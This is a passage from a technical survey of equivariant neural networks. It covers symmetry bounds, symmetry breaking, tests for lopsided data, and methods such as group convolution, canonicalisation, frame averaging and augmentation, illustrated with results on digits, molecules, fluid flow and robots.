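An equivariant model's answers may differ along an orbit, so the calculation first applies the inverse of each transformation to the corresponding true answer and then takes the variance. This version requires that ρ(g) preserve lengths. In the previous section's example of a water molecule in an electric field, the field added a force of 0.30 in a fixed direction. If all orientations in the plane are equally likely, the added force averages to zero after the inverse rotations. The best equivariant model therefore omits the field's contribution and has an error of 0.30 in every orientation.

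If the symmetry is correct, the variance and the bound are both zero. A model can reach this bound only if its layers can express the true function, and *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) assumes that they can in this case.

#### Digits and robots

Wang and colleagues tested the bound with a digit classifier that was invariant to the eight rotations and reflections that map a square onto itself. They expected at most 90% accuracy on printed digits, because 6s and 9s make up a fifth of the images and it should misclassify half of those. The classifier reached 92.5%, compared with 96.6% for an ordinary network. It recognised 63% of the 6s and 76% of the 9s, while the ordinary network recognised about 95% and 96%. Wang and colleagues suspect that in some fonts a turned 9 differs slightly from a 6. In those fonts the two digits lie on different orbits, so the bound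 does not apply to them.

On handwritten digits, the invariant classifier's accuracy dropped most for the 2s, from 98.6% to 91.8%. A designer who considered only rotations would have missed that a flipped 2 can look like a 5.

In another experiment, a simulated robot had to either stack two objects or sort them by pushing a red cube left and a yellow triangle right. Mirroring the scene should mirror the robot's movements when it stacks but not when it sorts. A mirror-equivariant controller can therefore do no better than chance (50%) at sorting, so if a fraction c of the tasks are stacking tasks, its overall success rate can be at most 0.5 + 0.5c. Its measured success rate stayed close to this limit as c varied, while an ordinary network's hardly changed.

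*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022), which introduced the three terms, found that extrinsic equivariance may help learning, but Wang and colleagues later gave cases where it hurts. In one, they coloured the two sides of the sorting robot's workspace in different shades of grey, so that a mirrored scene never matched a real one. The equivariant controller could in principle succeed, but only by learning the shades, and it succeeded 71.5% of the time. The ordinary network could distinguish left from right directly and succeeded 99.5% of the time. Imposing a symmetry can therefore rule out the easiest solution even when the symmetry is consistent with every training example.

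### Perfectly symmetric inputs

Even a correct symmetry causes trouble when an input is itself symmetric. Suppose a transformation h leaves x unchanged, so hx = x. Then

f(x) = f(hx) = ρ(h)f(x),

and h must leave the output unchanged too. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024) concludes that an equivariant model can never perfectly fit an example whose answer is less symmetric than its input.

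Suppose a robot is driving straight at a pillar in a scene that is its own mirror image. Let s be the steering angle, positive for left and negative for right. Reflection changes s to −s but leaves the scene unchanged, so a mirror-equivariant controller must choose s = −s, which means s = 0, and the robot hits the pillar. Steering left or right would avoid it, but these two solutions are symmetric only as a pair. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking. In explicit symmetry breaking, the underlying rules are asymmetric, as they are for the falling ball when gravity is not included in the model's input.

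*Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) describes two views of the problem. In the first, the input lacks information, such as which side the robot should prefer, and the designer should add it. The gradient of the loss can indicate what kind of extra input the model needs. In the second, all the less symmetric answers are equally valid, so the model should be able to produce any of them.

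Adding random noise to the input is a simple way to do the latter. With noise ε, the scene x + ε is no longer its own mirror image, so the controller can steer. If h acts linearly, then

f(x + hε) = f(h(x + ε)) = ρ(h)f(x + ε).

When the noise ε and its mirror image hε are equally likely, left and right turns of the same size are equally likely. The distribution of answers is then symmetric, even though each individual turn is not. The training loss has to allow such a spread of answers, and squared error does not. If half the training examples go left and half go right, squared error is smallest at their average, so a model that minimizes it goes straight ahead whether or not it is given noise.

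A designer can also relax the constraint by running an unconstrained layer beside each equivariant one and penalising the unconstrained layer's weights, so that the network departs from the symmetry only where this improves the fit to the data. A controller built this way could learn to always go left, but the designer loses the exact guarantee of symmetry and has to measure the equivariance error.

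The same algebra applies inside a network. A carbon dioxide molecule is straight, with an oxygen at each end, so a half turn about the carbon swaps the oxygens and leaves the molecule looking the same. If a rotation-equivariant layer summarises the molecule by a single vector, that vector must lie along the molecule's axis, because rotations about the axis also leave the molecule unchanged. The vector must also be zero, because the half turn would otherwise reverse it. The layer has lost the molecule's direction, which later layers cannot recover from the vector alone. *Reducing Symmetry Increase in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) gives a necessary condition for avoiding such losses. For every type of symmetry an input can have, the feature space must contain elements with exactly that symmetry.

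### Symmetric tasks and lopsided data

A data distribution is symmetric if x and gx are equally common, p(gx) = p(x). A symmetric task can have an asymmetric distribution. For example, a mug is still a mug upside down, but most photographs show mugs upright. A distribution can also be symmetric when the task is not. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of 6s and 9s, in a font where each is the other rotated by a half turn. Rotating every image by a half turn leaves the distribution unchanged, but a classifier invariant to that rotation would give a 6 and its rotated copy, a 9, the same label, so it would get half the dataset wrong.

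In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) study symmetric tasks with asymmetric data, which they call distributional symmetry breaking. They measure it with a classifier test that needs no labels. The user splits the data in half, applies a random transformation to every input in one half, and trains a small network to tell which half an input came from. If the original distribution is symmetric, the halves look alike and the network's accuracy on held-out inputs is about 50%. If every object has one recognisable standard pose, accuracy can approach 100% for a continuous group. For the four quarter turns the maximum is 87.5%, because a quarter of the random turns are by zero degrees and leave the image unchanged.

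All the datasets in the study were lopsided. Handwritten digits scored 86.9% under quarter turns, almost the maximum. ModelNet40, a collection of computer models of everyday objects, scored 93.9% under rotations in space. QM9, with about 133,000 small molecules, scored 98.3%, probably because the software that generated the structures also aligned them. The ordering of atoms can be lopsided too. In a dataset that describes crystals as text, a classifier recognised shuffled lists of atoms with 95% accuracy.

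Lawrence and colleagues then compared ordinary networks, the same networks trained on rotated copies of the data, and equivariant networks. Higher numbers in this table are better for the digits and objects, and lower numbers are better for the molecular properties.

| Task | Ordinary, original test set | Ordinary, rotated test set | Augmented, original test set | Equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
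| Handwritten digits, accuracy | 98.8% | 40.7% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| ModelNet40 objects, accuracy | 78.1% | 16.9% | 62.0% | 60.1% |
| QM9 heat capacity, error (mcal/mol K) | 143 | 210 | 146 | 110 |
| QM9 dipole strength, error (0.001 debye) | 275 | 471 | 245 | 131 |
| QM7b dipole vector, error (0.001 atomic units) | 100 | 161 | 52 | 41 |

QM7b is a smaller set of molecules, and a dipole measures how unevenly a molecule's charge is spread. The ordinary networks did much worse on rotated inputs, as expected. In the original orientations, symmetry lowered scores by 16 to 18 percentage points on ModelNet40 but mostly helped on molecules, which is surprising because QM9 is more strongly aligned than ModelNet40.

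#### When alignment carries information

An equivariant network cannot benefit from inputs being in a standard pose. By the orbit-error theorem, its loss on gx equals its loss on x for every setting of its weights, so gradient descent produces the same weights however each training example is oriented. This matters only if the pose helps predict the answer.

Lawrence and colleagues tried to predict the label from an input's orientation alone, then repeated the attempt after randomly rotating the inputs. The ratio of the two results is near 1 if orientation is uninformative. It was 1.41 for ModelNet40 and between 1.02 and 1.05 for the QM9 properties they tested. They also built an extreme case by turning every QM7b molecule so that its dipole lay along one axis. The ratio there was 3.54, and an ordinary network slightly outperformed the equivariant one, although the difference was about the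 size of the variation between runs.

An uninformative pose explains why symmetry does no harm on QM9, but not why it helps. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that it helps because small groups of atoms recur in many orientations within and across molecules, so a network gains from treating them all alike. The classifier test scored 65.9% on such fragments, compared with 98.3% on whole molecules. But small patches of ModelNet40 objects also scored low, and symmetry still hurt performance on that dataset, so recurring fragments can be only part of the explanation.

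Their theory shows that symmetry can hurt even when the true answers are exactly invariant. They analyse ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Let there be d input variables, of which the symmetry leaves d₀ independent invariant combinations, n training examples and noise of variance σ². If n > d + 1 and the penalty shrinks to zero, the expected errors beyond the noise are

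σ²d / (n − d − 1) without augmentation and σ²d₀ / (n − d₀ − 1) with it.

For this problem, augmenting the data with every transformed copy is equivalent to using only the invariant combinations. In the previous section's example, with ten interchangeable variables, 31 examples and σ² = 1, augmentation reduces the error from 0.50 to 1/29, or about 0.03. The formulas hold no matter how lopsided the inputs are. Elesedy and Zaidi's method of averaging a fitted model over each orbit is riskier because its error can grow without limit on lopsided data.

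When there are more variables than examples, augmentation can make predictions worse. Suppose an invariant quantity in the data, such as an object's size, always varies with a non-invariant one, such as its height above the ground. An ordinary model can use the height as a second measurement of the size, but augmentation scrambles the height. Lawrence and colleagues prove that when such correlations are very strong and involve fewer directions than there are examples, augmentation increases the variance of the predictions while their average error stays at zero, so the total error rises. Even on perfectly symmetric data, the error with augmentation grows very large as the number of invariant combinations of variables approaches the number of examples.

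### Cars and blood vessels

Rygiel and colleagues looked for the same pattern in fluid dynamics, where a network can replace a simulation that takes hours or days. They built AB-GATr, an E(3)-equivariant network, and compared it with AB-UPT, a leading network without built-in symmetry. The table gives each network's error in predicting flow velocity, as a percentage of the magnitude of the true velocity field.

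| Dataset (training shapes) | AB-UPT | AB-UPT, rotated test set | AB-UPT trained on rotated copies | AB-GATr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (789) | 1.31 | 147 | 2.38 | 2.19 |
| Synthetic coronary arteries (1,600) | 2.02 | 96.7 | 1.37 | 0.98 |
| Brain aneurysms (8,495) | 25.5 | 26.1 | 13.0 | 10.9 |
| Aortic aneurysms (90) | 57.5 | 109 | 46.1 | 39.0 |

The cars all face the same way in the same wind, so AB-UPT can learn a single wind direction, while the equivariant AB-GATr has to infer from each car's shape which end is the front. Equivariance therefore raised the velocity error from 1.31% to 2.19% and the surface pressure error from 5.30% to 6.31%. The classifier test scored about 99% on the cars and the label-dependence ratio was about 2.5, so both of Lawrence and colleagues' measures correctly detected the problem.

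AB-UPT's advantage depended on the cars' orientation. Turning the test cars by up to 5 degrees raised its velocity error to 10.5%. Training on rotations of up to 30 degrees prevented such an increase within that range, but its pressure error rose from 5.8% to 122% on rotations of up to 60 degrees. AB-GATr's errors did not change. This does not mean that it can handle a crosswind, because the test rotates the wind along with the car, and a car at an angle to the wind is a different physical problem.

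Rygiel and colleagues found that equivariance helped on all three blood-flow datasets, even in the original orientations. The brain aneurysms have no common alignment, with a classifier score of about 61%, and AB-UPT did almost equally badly on original and rotated vessels. Equivariance still helped on the brain aneurysms even though they were the largest of the four datasets. AB-GATr also beat AB-UPT with augmentation on every blood-flow measure, but on car pressure the augmented network was slightly better (6.23% against 6.31%). The two designs also differ in ways other than symmetry, including how they represent geometry, so the remaining gap may not be due to equivariance alone. On the aortic aneurysms, which came from real patients, AB-GATr's error was still 39%.

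### The order of checks

Lawrence and colleagues provide a flowchart for deciding whether to use a symmetry method, but it starts from the assumption that the task is symmetric. A practitioner should test that assumption first.

1. Transform some inputs, along with any forces and boundary conditions, and obtain the correct answers independently of the model. If they do not follow the rule ρ(g), shrink the group or supply the missing input. If neither is possible, the minimum-error formula shows what keeping the symmetry would cost, provided that one can estimate how common each input is.
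2. Look for inputs that some transformation leaves unchanged although it changes their correct answers. If they matter, the model needs extra information, noise with a suitable loss, or a relaxed constraint.
3. Run the classifier test on unlabelled data. A score near 50% means that the classifier found no preferred versions of the inputs, so a symmetric model has little to lose.
4. If the score is high, ask whether the model will meet versions that are rare or absent in the training data. If it will, use a symmetry method, because an ordinary network's good test score does not carry over to them.
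5. If it will not, measure how well orientation alone predicts the labels. With a ratio near 1, a symmetry method is still a sensible default, as the molecules show. With a ratio well above 1, train both kinds of model and compare them on held-out data. Lawrence and colleagues have not established a threshold, but symmetry already hurt ModelNet40 at 1.41.

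## Ways to build a symmetry into a model

A designer can build a chosen symmetry group into a model or train the model to respect it. Building it in means restricting what the layers receive or compute, or surrounding an ordinary network with steps that cancel the transformation. These methods can make the symmetry exact for any weights, whereas training on transformed copies of the data or penalising asymmetric outputs makes it approximate at best.

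### Layers that can only be equivariant

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. If g acts on the input through ρ₁(g) and on the output through ρ₂(g), the layer is equivariant when

Wρ₁(g) = ρ₂(g)W for every g.

If the group only rearranges the entries of the input, this equation forces certain weights to be equal. *Recent developments in geometric machine learning* (Jegelka and Tahmasebi, 2025) states that W_ij must equal W_kl when some member of the group moves entry i to k and entry j to l. A layer that maps 100 numbers to 100 numbers normally has 10,000 free weights. If the numbers are arranged in a ring and the group consists of shifts around it, 100 free weights remain and the layer is a convolution. If the group contains every reordering, only two remain, and each output is a multiple of the matching input plus a multiple of the sum of all the inputs.

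Cohen and Welling extended this weight sharing to quarter turns. Their layer applies each filter in four orientations at every position:

[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(g⁻¹y),

where g now combines a shift with a rotation. The output has four planes, one for each orientation of the filter. If a rotation u acts on the image, the pixel value at y becomes f(u⁻¹y). Replacing y by uy in the sum gives Σ_y f(y) ψ(g⁻¹uy), which is the original output at u⁻¹g. The rotation has turned each plane and moved it into another plane's place, but the values are the same. Later layers sum over orientations as well as positions, and a maximum over the four orientations at the end makes the output invariant. The cost is about that of an ordinary convolution with four times as many filters.

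Cohen and Welling tested the layer in 2016 on handwritten digits at random angles, with 12,000 images for training and validation and 50,000 for testing. An ordinary seven-layer network misclassified 5.03% of the test digits. With group convolutions and half as many filters per layer, which kept the number of weights about the same, the error fell to 2.28%, compared with a previous best of 3.98%. A version that discarded the orientation after every layer had an error of 3.21%, which supports their argument for keeping it until the end. The training digits were rotated too, so the result shows that the symmetry reduced the need for training data but doesn't show whether it helped with unseen orientations.

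Group convolution needs a copy of each filter for every rotation, so it suits small groups. According to *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* (2025), the equivariance error vanishes when a transformation maps the pixel grid onto itself, as quarter turns and whole-pixel shifts do on square pixels. A 45-degree turn puts most pixels between grid points, so the computer has to interpolate, which introduces error. *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025), which uses eight rotations, therefore overstates the case when it describes its network as exactly equivariant at multiples of 45 degrees.

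#### Layers that carry vectors

Atoms do not sit on a grid, so a layer for molecules can be exact for every rotation, apart from rounding. In a rule from Satorras and colleagues that Jegelka and Tahmasebi present, each atom has a position x_i and a list of features h_i, such as its element. The layer updates the position to

x_i′ = x_i + C Σ_{j≠i} (x_i − x_j) φ(h_i, h_j, ‖x_i − x_j‖²),

where C is a constant and φ is an ordinary network with one number as its output. Rotating and translating the molecule turns every x_i into Rx_i + t. The distances stay the same, so φ does too, while each difference x_i − x_j becomes R(x_i − x_j). The new position is therefore Rx_i′ + t, as equivariance requires. The same calculation works for reflections.

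This layer can move an atom only along the lines that join it to other atoms. In a flat molecule, all these lines lie in the plane, so no output can point out of it. Other networks can produce more kinds of output by multiplying vectors. Multiplying each component of one 3D vector by each component of another gives nine products, which can be combined into three sets that never mix under rotation: one number (the dot product), three numbers (the cross product) and five numbers that together describe a shape rather than a single direction. Fixed formulas define these combinations, and the network learns only how much of each set to use.

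With only vectors and linear layers, an equivariant network may be unable to approximate some equivariant functions. Jegelka and Tahmasebi note that products of high enough order remove this limit, but Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) point out in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that such products take a lot of computation. The extra computation can be worthwhile when data are hard to obtain. The developers of NequIP, a molecular model of this type, reported that it outperformed existing models with up to a thousand times less training data.

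### Invariant inputs and local frames

A designer can also keep the layers unchanged and restrict their input to invariant features, as in the energy model that used only interatomic distances. If the features s(x) satisfy s(gx) = s(x) for every symmetry transformation g, then h(s(x)) is invariant for any function h. However, s might discard information that the task requires.

For rotations and reflections, inner products discard nothing that an invariant function could use. Jegelka and Tahmasebi cite a result of Villar and colleagues that every invariant function of vectors v₁, …, v_n has the form

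f(v₁, …, v_n) = h(all products v_iᵀv_j),

and every equivariant function with a vector as its output has the form

f(v₁, …, v_n) = Σ_t h_t(all products v_iᵀv_j) v_t.

Subtracting one atom's position from all the others before taking inner products removes the effect of translations. Adding determinants, which change sign under reflection, lets the model distinguish a molecule from its mirror image. An ordinary network can then learn h, the function that maps these inputs to the output. A thousand vectors have about half a million inner products, but a model does not need all of them.

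Local coordinate frames are an alternative that keeps directions. The designer attaches an origin t and three axes, the columns of a rotation matrix R, to one part of the object. Another point x then has the local coordinates Rᵀ(x − t). If the whole object rotates by Q and shifts by s, the frame moves with it, and the local coordinates become

(QR)ᵀ(Qx + s − Qt − s) = Rᵀ(x − t).

An ordinary network can use coordinates measured in a local frame without restriction, and multiplying a local output vector by the frame's rotation matrix R converts it back to the original coordinates. Invariant point attention in AlphaFold 2 uses such frames, as do the protein generators Chroma and RFDiffusion. If the third axis follows the right-hand rule, a structure and its mirror image have different local coordinates, so the model can distinguish them. The method fails if the atoms that define a frame lie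 on a straight line, because the rotation about that line is then undetermined.

### Making a function invariant by hand

The other exact methods work with any function, even one unrelated to the symmetry. One example is f = ab + 2c, where a, b, c and d are the pixels of a two-by-two image, clockwise from the top left. The table gives the value of f after each quarter turn of an image that starts with a = 4, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 0.

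| Clockwise turn | a | b | c | d | ab + 2c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 90° | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 180° | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 270° | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Averaging the last column gives 5.75. The four turns produce the same four images whichever version the user starts from, so the average is the same. The averaged function is (ab + bc + cd + da)/4 + (a + b + c + d)/2, which does not change when the letters move round by one place.

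For canonicalisation, the standard pose could be the one with the brightest pixel at the top left. All four versions of the image then become 4, 1, 3, 0, and the answer is 10. Both new functions are exactly invariant, but they give different answers for the same image.

Averaging can also remove everything useful from a function. For example, a − b averages to zero for every image, whereas canonicalisation turns it into the brightest pixel minus its clockwise neighbour. Training the network with averaging in place can avoid this because the weights can adapt, but the weights of a network trained without averaging have not adapted to it.

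### Moving the input to a standard pose

In general, let h(x) be the transformation that takes the standard pose to x. It has to follow the input, so that h(gx) = g h(x). The canonicalised model is

f̂(x) = ρ(h(x)) f(h(x)⁻¹x).

Replacing x by gx leaves h(x)⁻¹x unchanged and applies ρ(g) to the output, so f̂ is exactly equivariant. Computing f̂ takes only one pass through the network, plus finding the pose. f̂ can represent every equivariant function that f can, because the formula leaves equivariant functions unchanged.

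When two pixels tie for brightest, a change too small to see can greatly alter the canonicalised answer. In the image 4, 1, 4, 0, the first and third pixels tie. Raising the first to 4.01 makes the answer 12.01, but raising the third to 4.01 instead makes it 8, which is a third lower. Averaging gives about 6.51 in both cases.

For some groups, every choice of pose has such jumps. Dym and colleagues give the example of numbers that count as the same when they differ by a whole number, like positions on a dial measured in turns. A canonicalisation y may only add a whole number to x. If y is continuous, that whole number cannot change as x goes from 0 to 1, so y(1) = y(0) + 1. But 0 and 1 are the same position, so y(1) must equal y(0), which means y cannot be continuous.

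Using related arguments from topology, they prove that no continuous canonicalisation exists for rotations of two or more points in a plane, or three or more in space. The same is true for reorderings of two or more points in a plane or in space. Sorting works for plain numbers, but if points are sorted by horizontal coordinate, two with nearly equal coordinates can swap places after a tiny movement. Translations cause no problem, since a designer can always subtract the first point's position from the rest.

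The orbit-error theorem still holds for a discontinuous model. The jumps occur between inputs on different orbits, so the model may assign very different energies to two almost identical molecules. This is a serious fault if the model computes forces by differentiating the energy.

### Averaging over transformed copies

Group averaging uses every transformation:

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g ρ(g) f(g⁻¹x).

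Averaging a network f over a symmetry group G makes the symmetry exact, preserves continuity and can express any equivariant function that f can. But it requires |G| passes through the network, which is easy for four quarter turns and impossible for the 100! orders of 100 points. For a continuous group, an integral replaces the sum in the average.

Frame averaging reduces computation by averaging over a small set of transformations F(x) that transforms with the input, so that F(gx) = gF(x). For a cloud of points, the designer can place the origin at the centre and align the axes with the directions in which the points spread out most. Each of the three axes can point either way, which gives eight frames, or four without reflections. Like canonicalisation, this breaks down when two directions have equal spread. Dym and colleagues prove that, for reorderings of n points in two or more dimensions,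 the only frame that keeps every continuous function continuous after averaging is the full set of n! orders. For rotations in a plane, no finite frame does so.

Their remedy is to weight the frames unequally, so that a frame's weight falls to zero as the frame becomes ambiguous. For n points in a plane, the model can rotate the whole set to place each point in turn on the horizontal axis, run the network on each rotated copy, and give less weight to copies aligned using a point close to the origin, where its direction is unreliable. This takes at most n passes through the network, and a similar construction in three dimensions takes n(n − 1).

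Dym and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits turned into sets of 100 points in random order. An ordinary network classified 25.5% correctly. Sorting the points from left to right raised this to 85.6%, and two versions of weighted frames reached 88.4% and 88.7%. Those two scores required 25 random samples from the frame per digit. With one sample, weighted frames scored about 75%, worse than sorting. Averaging over 25 random orders from the whole group gave only 22.6%.

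That last result is consistent with a theorem that Jegelka and Tahmasebi report, by which a random subset S can approximate a whole group G with a squared error at most proportional to log|G|/|S|. In their example, a group of about a million sign changes needed only 32 random members. For 100 points, though, log|G| is about 364, so 25 samples are far too few for the bound to be informative. They also report that exact symmetry is much harder to reach by averaging, and requires the whole group even for polynomials of moderate degree.

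### Training for symmetry

Data augmentation keeps the ordinary network and changes the training objective to

minimise the average of L(f(gx), ρ(g)y) over examples (x, y) and random g.

Data augmentation trains the network on transformed versions of each example. It doesn't restrict which functions the network can represent, and it adds no computation when the model is in use, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will respect the symmetry on any particular input. Training takes longer because the network has to learn the same thing in many versions, though it may not need all of them. For some standard estimation problems, Jegelka and Tahmasebi report that a number of random transformations proportional to log|G| gives the full statistical benefit, where |G| is the number of transformations in the symmetry group. Fifty items, for example, have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders, and the natural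 logarithm of that number is about 148. The benefit concerns average error, so the model may still make mistakes on rare orders.

A penalty in the loss measures the asymmetry directly:

L(f(x), y) + λ‖f(gx) − ρ(g)f(x)‖².

The second term does not depend on the correct answer, so it can also use unlabelled inputs, but it requires another pass through the network. A small λ may leave some asymmetry in the network where that fits the data better, while a very large λ may lead to a constant output, which is invariant but useless. Some methods also let the network learn how its outputs should transform, instead of fixing ρ in advance. Jegelka and Tahmasebi warn that the learned transformations may not combine properly, so that applying the one for a 45-degree turn twice gives a different result from applying the one for a 90-degree turn once.

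### Adding a symmetry to a trained network

Many users start from a large network that someone else has already trained, so they cannot change its layers. Basu, Katdare and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Equivariant Transfer Learning from Pretrained Models*, compared three wrappers for a trained network M and a finite group. The first, equitune, is plain averaging. The second, equizero, tries every g and keeps only the version g* with the best score:

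M₀(x) = g*⁻¹M(g*x), where g* minimises l(M(gx)).

The score l comes from the network's own output, such as its confidence. The third, λ-equitune, takes a weighted average:

M_λ(x) = Σ_g λ(gx) g⁻¹M(gx) / Σ_g λ(gx).

λ-equitune reduces to equitune when all the weights are equal, and to equizero when all the weight is on g*. λ-equitune is always exactly equivariant, while equizero is exactly equivariant if there are no ties for the best score. With a flexible enough M, λ-equitune can approximate any continuous equivariant function.

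Basu and colleagues suspected that plain averaging would do badly because a trained network handles some versions of an input much better than others. CLIP's accuracy, for example, fell sharply when they rotated photographs by random quarter turns. Equitune recovered part of the loss. Equizero, which kept the orientation in which image and text matched best, did better than Equitune with all four image encoders they tried.

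The difference was largest on SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands into actions, such as "run twice" into RUN RUN. In one part, the network learns "jump" and "run twice" but has to translate "jump twice". The symmetry group swaps verbs in the command and the matching actions in the output. An ordinary recurrent network got 0.0% of the test commands right, equitune 7.1% and equizero 75.2%. In another part, where the group swaps directions, the scores were 0.4%, 28.2% and 81.7%. Under the verb swap, "jump twice" is a transformed copy of "run twice" rather than a new kind of input, because Basu and colleagues supplied the knowledge that the two verbs play the same role.

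Equizero depends on a reliable score. On rotated photographs with the image networks AlexNet and ResNet, Basu and colleagues tried the highest class probability and the spread of the probabilities as the score, and equizero did worse than equitune with both. λ-equitune did better than either method, but it has to learn its weights from data first, so under a strict definition it is not zero-shot. It was also slower, taking 23.5 seconds on one CLIP test while the others took about 14.

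Equizero was also applied to the language model GPT-2, with a group that swapped words such as "straight" and "gay". The classifier that rated the attitude of the generated sentences gave very different scores to some pairs that differed only in the swapped word. It therefore did not meet the orbit-error theorem's requirement that the loss respect the symmetry.

#### Learning which transformations to try

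Newer methods replace a fixed rule with a probability distribution over transformations. In *Learning Probabilistic Symmetrization for Architecture Agnostic Equivariance* (2023), the model is

f̂(x) = average of ρ(g) f(g⁻¹x) over random g from p(g | x).

Another method draws transformations g from a distribution p(g | x) that depends on the input x, and averages g f(g⁻¹x) over them, where f is any model. The average is equivariant if the distribution transforms with the input, so that p(hg | hx) = p(g | x) for every transformation h in the group. A uniform distribution gives group averaging, and one that always brings the input to the same pose gives canonicalisation. A network learns p along with f, so p can concentrate on the useful transformations. Computing the average accurately may require many samples. With only a few, the output varies randomly between runs, although its distribution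 is still equivariant.

Kim (2026), in *Architecture-Agnostic Invariances for Deep Learning*, shows why a single best pose may not be enough. For one rotated digit, the likely rotations clustered around −20, 135 and 180 degrees. *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* (2026) finds such candidates for a trained network by starting from a random transformation and moving step by step towards ones that make the input resemble familiar data. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) uses large pretrained models to choose the pose. Without further training, it matched or beat a purpose-trained canonicaliser on three sets of rotated images, and beat it by up to 11 percentage points on images from outside that canonicaliser's training data. Both methods replace an exact rule for the pose with an estimate of how familiar the input looks, which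 can be wrong.

### A test on moving fluids

Xu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *PACE-FNO*, applied canonicalisation to a Fourier neural operator, a network that predicts the later state of a whole field, such as the velocity at every point of a fluid, from its current state. They shifted the starting fields and added a uniform background velocity. Neither change affects the physics, but both can make a field unlike those the network was trained on.

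A small network estimates how far the pattern has shifted, and the average of the field gives the background velocity. The method removes both, lets the operator predict and then restores them. The restoring step g_T differs from the removing step g₀, because a background velocity v carries the pattern a further distance vT in time T:

prediction = g_T · operator(g₀⁻¹ · input).

The table gives the error on shifted fields as a fraction of the size of the true field. Burgers' equation is a simple model of steepening waves.

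| System | Ordinary operator | With augmentation | With canonicalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, one dimension | 1.035 | 0.322 | 0.027 |
| Burgers, two dimensions | 0.614 | 0.204 | 0.076 |
| Shallow water | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.107 |
| Rotated and shifted vortices | 0.642 | 0.284 | 0.277 |

Xu and colleagues checked that the extra network was not responsible for the lower error by keeping it without moving the fields. On a two-dimensional Burgers test, this version had an error of 0.660, compared with 0.059 for the full method.

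The comparison with augmentation is uneven. For shallow water, the augmented training data had background flows of up to 0.2 times a reference wave speed, while the test flows were 0.3 to 0.8 times that speed. Augmentation over the full range might have done much better. On fields similar to the training data, canonicalisation roughly doubled the error for the one-dimensional Burgers equation, from 0.029 to 0.062.

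The advantage disappeared when the symmetry was inexact or absent. The vortices move in a square with joined edges, which arbitrary rotations do not preserve, and the gain over augmentation was tiny compared with the variation between training runs. Canonicalisation also made almost no difference on real weather from a later period than the training data, where no known transformation connects the two periods.

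Since the shift estimator is a trained network, the method lacks the exact guarantee of the canonicalisation formula. Xu and colleagues instead prove an error bound with separate terms for the operator's error in the standard pose and for the remaining misalignment of the input and output. The bound is small only if the estimator works on the new field.

### Measuring the equivariance error

A user can measure how well any of these methods has worked. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) uses the relative error

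‖f(gx) − ρ(g)f(x)‖ / ‖ρ(g)f(x)‖.

Dividing by the size of the output prevents a network from looking symmetric just because its outputs are small. The formula doesn't require correct answers, so a user can apply it to unlabelled inputs.

Even a network designed to be exactly symmetric rarely shows zero symmetry error when measured, because computers round numbers. For batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales the signals in a network, *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) found errors of about 10⁻⁹ in normal use and up to about 10⁻⁶ in training mode. Repeating a measurement at higher numerical precision helps to identify the cause of an error, because only rounding error shrinks. It also helps to measure the network before training, as *REViT-v2* (2026) does with random weights, because any symmetry found then must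 come from the design.

Larger errors often come from sampling. When a layer keeps only some of its values, fine patterns can turn into false coarse ones, an effect called aliasing. In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, simple subsampling raised the error from 0.134 to 0.217, and smoothing the signal before subsampling reduced it to 0.153. These errors can accumulate, and *Group Downsampling with Equivariant Anti-aliasing* (2025) observed them getting worse in deeper layers.

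Image borders are another source of broken symmetry. *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy* (2026) compared a network that joined opposite edges of the image with one that surrounded the image with zeros and used max pooling. The paper's measure of broken translation symmetry was about a thousand times larger for the second network, although the experiment does not show how much of the difference came from the padding and how much from the pooling. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026), which adds an adjustable degree of symmetry to pretrained image networks, attributes some remaining error under rotation to the borders.

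The measured error also depends on which angles are tested. A group convolution for quarter turns can have no error at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and a large one at 45, so a test that used only quarter turns would miss the problem, and an average over all angles would understate it. A better report gives the worst case and the error at each angle, including angles between those the designer built in. For images, part of the error comes from the test itself, because rotating the pixels requires interpolation. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* therefore compares the network's features with the raw pixels under the same rotation. At 22.5 degrees, the raw pixels showed a small discrepancy, and the network's was 2.8 times as large.

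The prediction error at each angle needs a separate plot, which should be flat for an exactly equivariant model on a symmetric task.

| Method | Guarantee | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group convolution | exact for the chosen transformations if they preserve the grid | a filter copy for each rotation | errors at angles in between |
| Vector layers | exact for all rotations, apart from rounding | heavy computation for higher products | simple versions cannot express some functions |
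| Invariant inputs | exact | many pairwise quantities | a poor choice of quantities discards information |
| Local frames | exact where the frame is well defined | building and tracking frames | atoms in a line leave the frame ambiguous |
| Canonicalisation | exact if the pose rule is exact | one pass plus finding the pose | jumps at ties, or a wrong pose from a learned estimator |
| Group averaging | exact over the whole group | one pass per transformation | blurs the outputs of a network trained without it |
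| Frame averaging | exact where the frame is well defined | a few passes | jumps at ties unless weights fade out |
| Learned distribution over transformations | exact on average | many samples | random variation with few samples |
| Data augmentation | none | longer training | errors outside the range of the training copies |
| Penalty in the loss | none | extra passes in training | leftover asymmetry, or outputs that barely vary |

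## How AlphaFold 2 builds in rotation and translation

AlphaFold 2 combines two of these methods. Most of the network works on invariant inputs, and the part that places atoms in space uses local frames.

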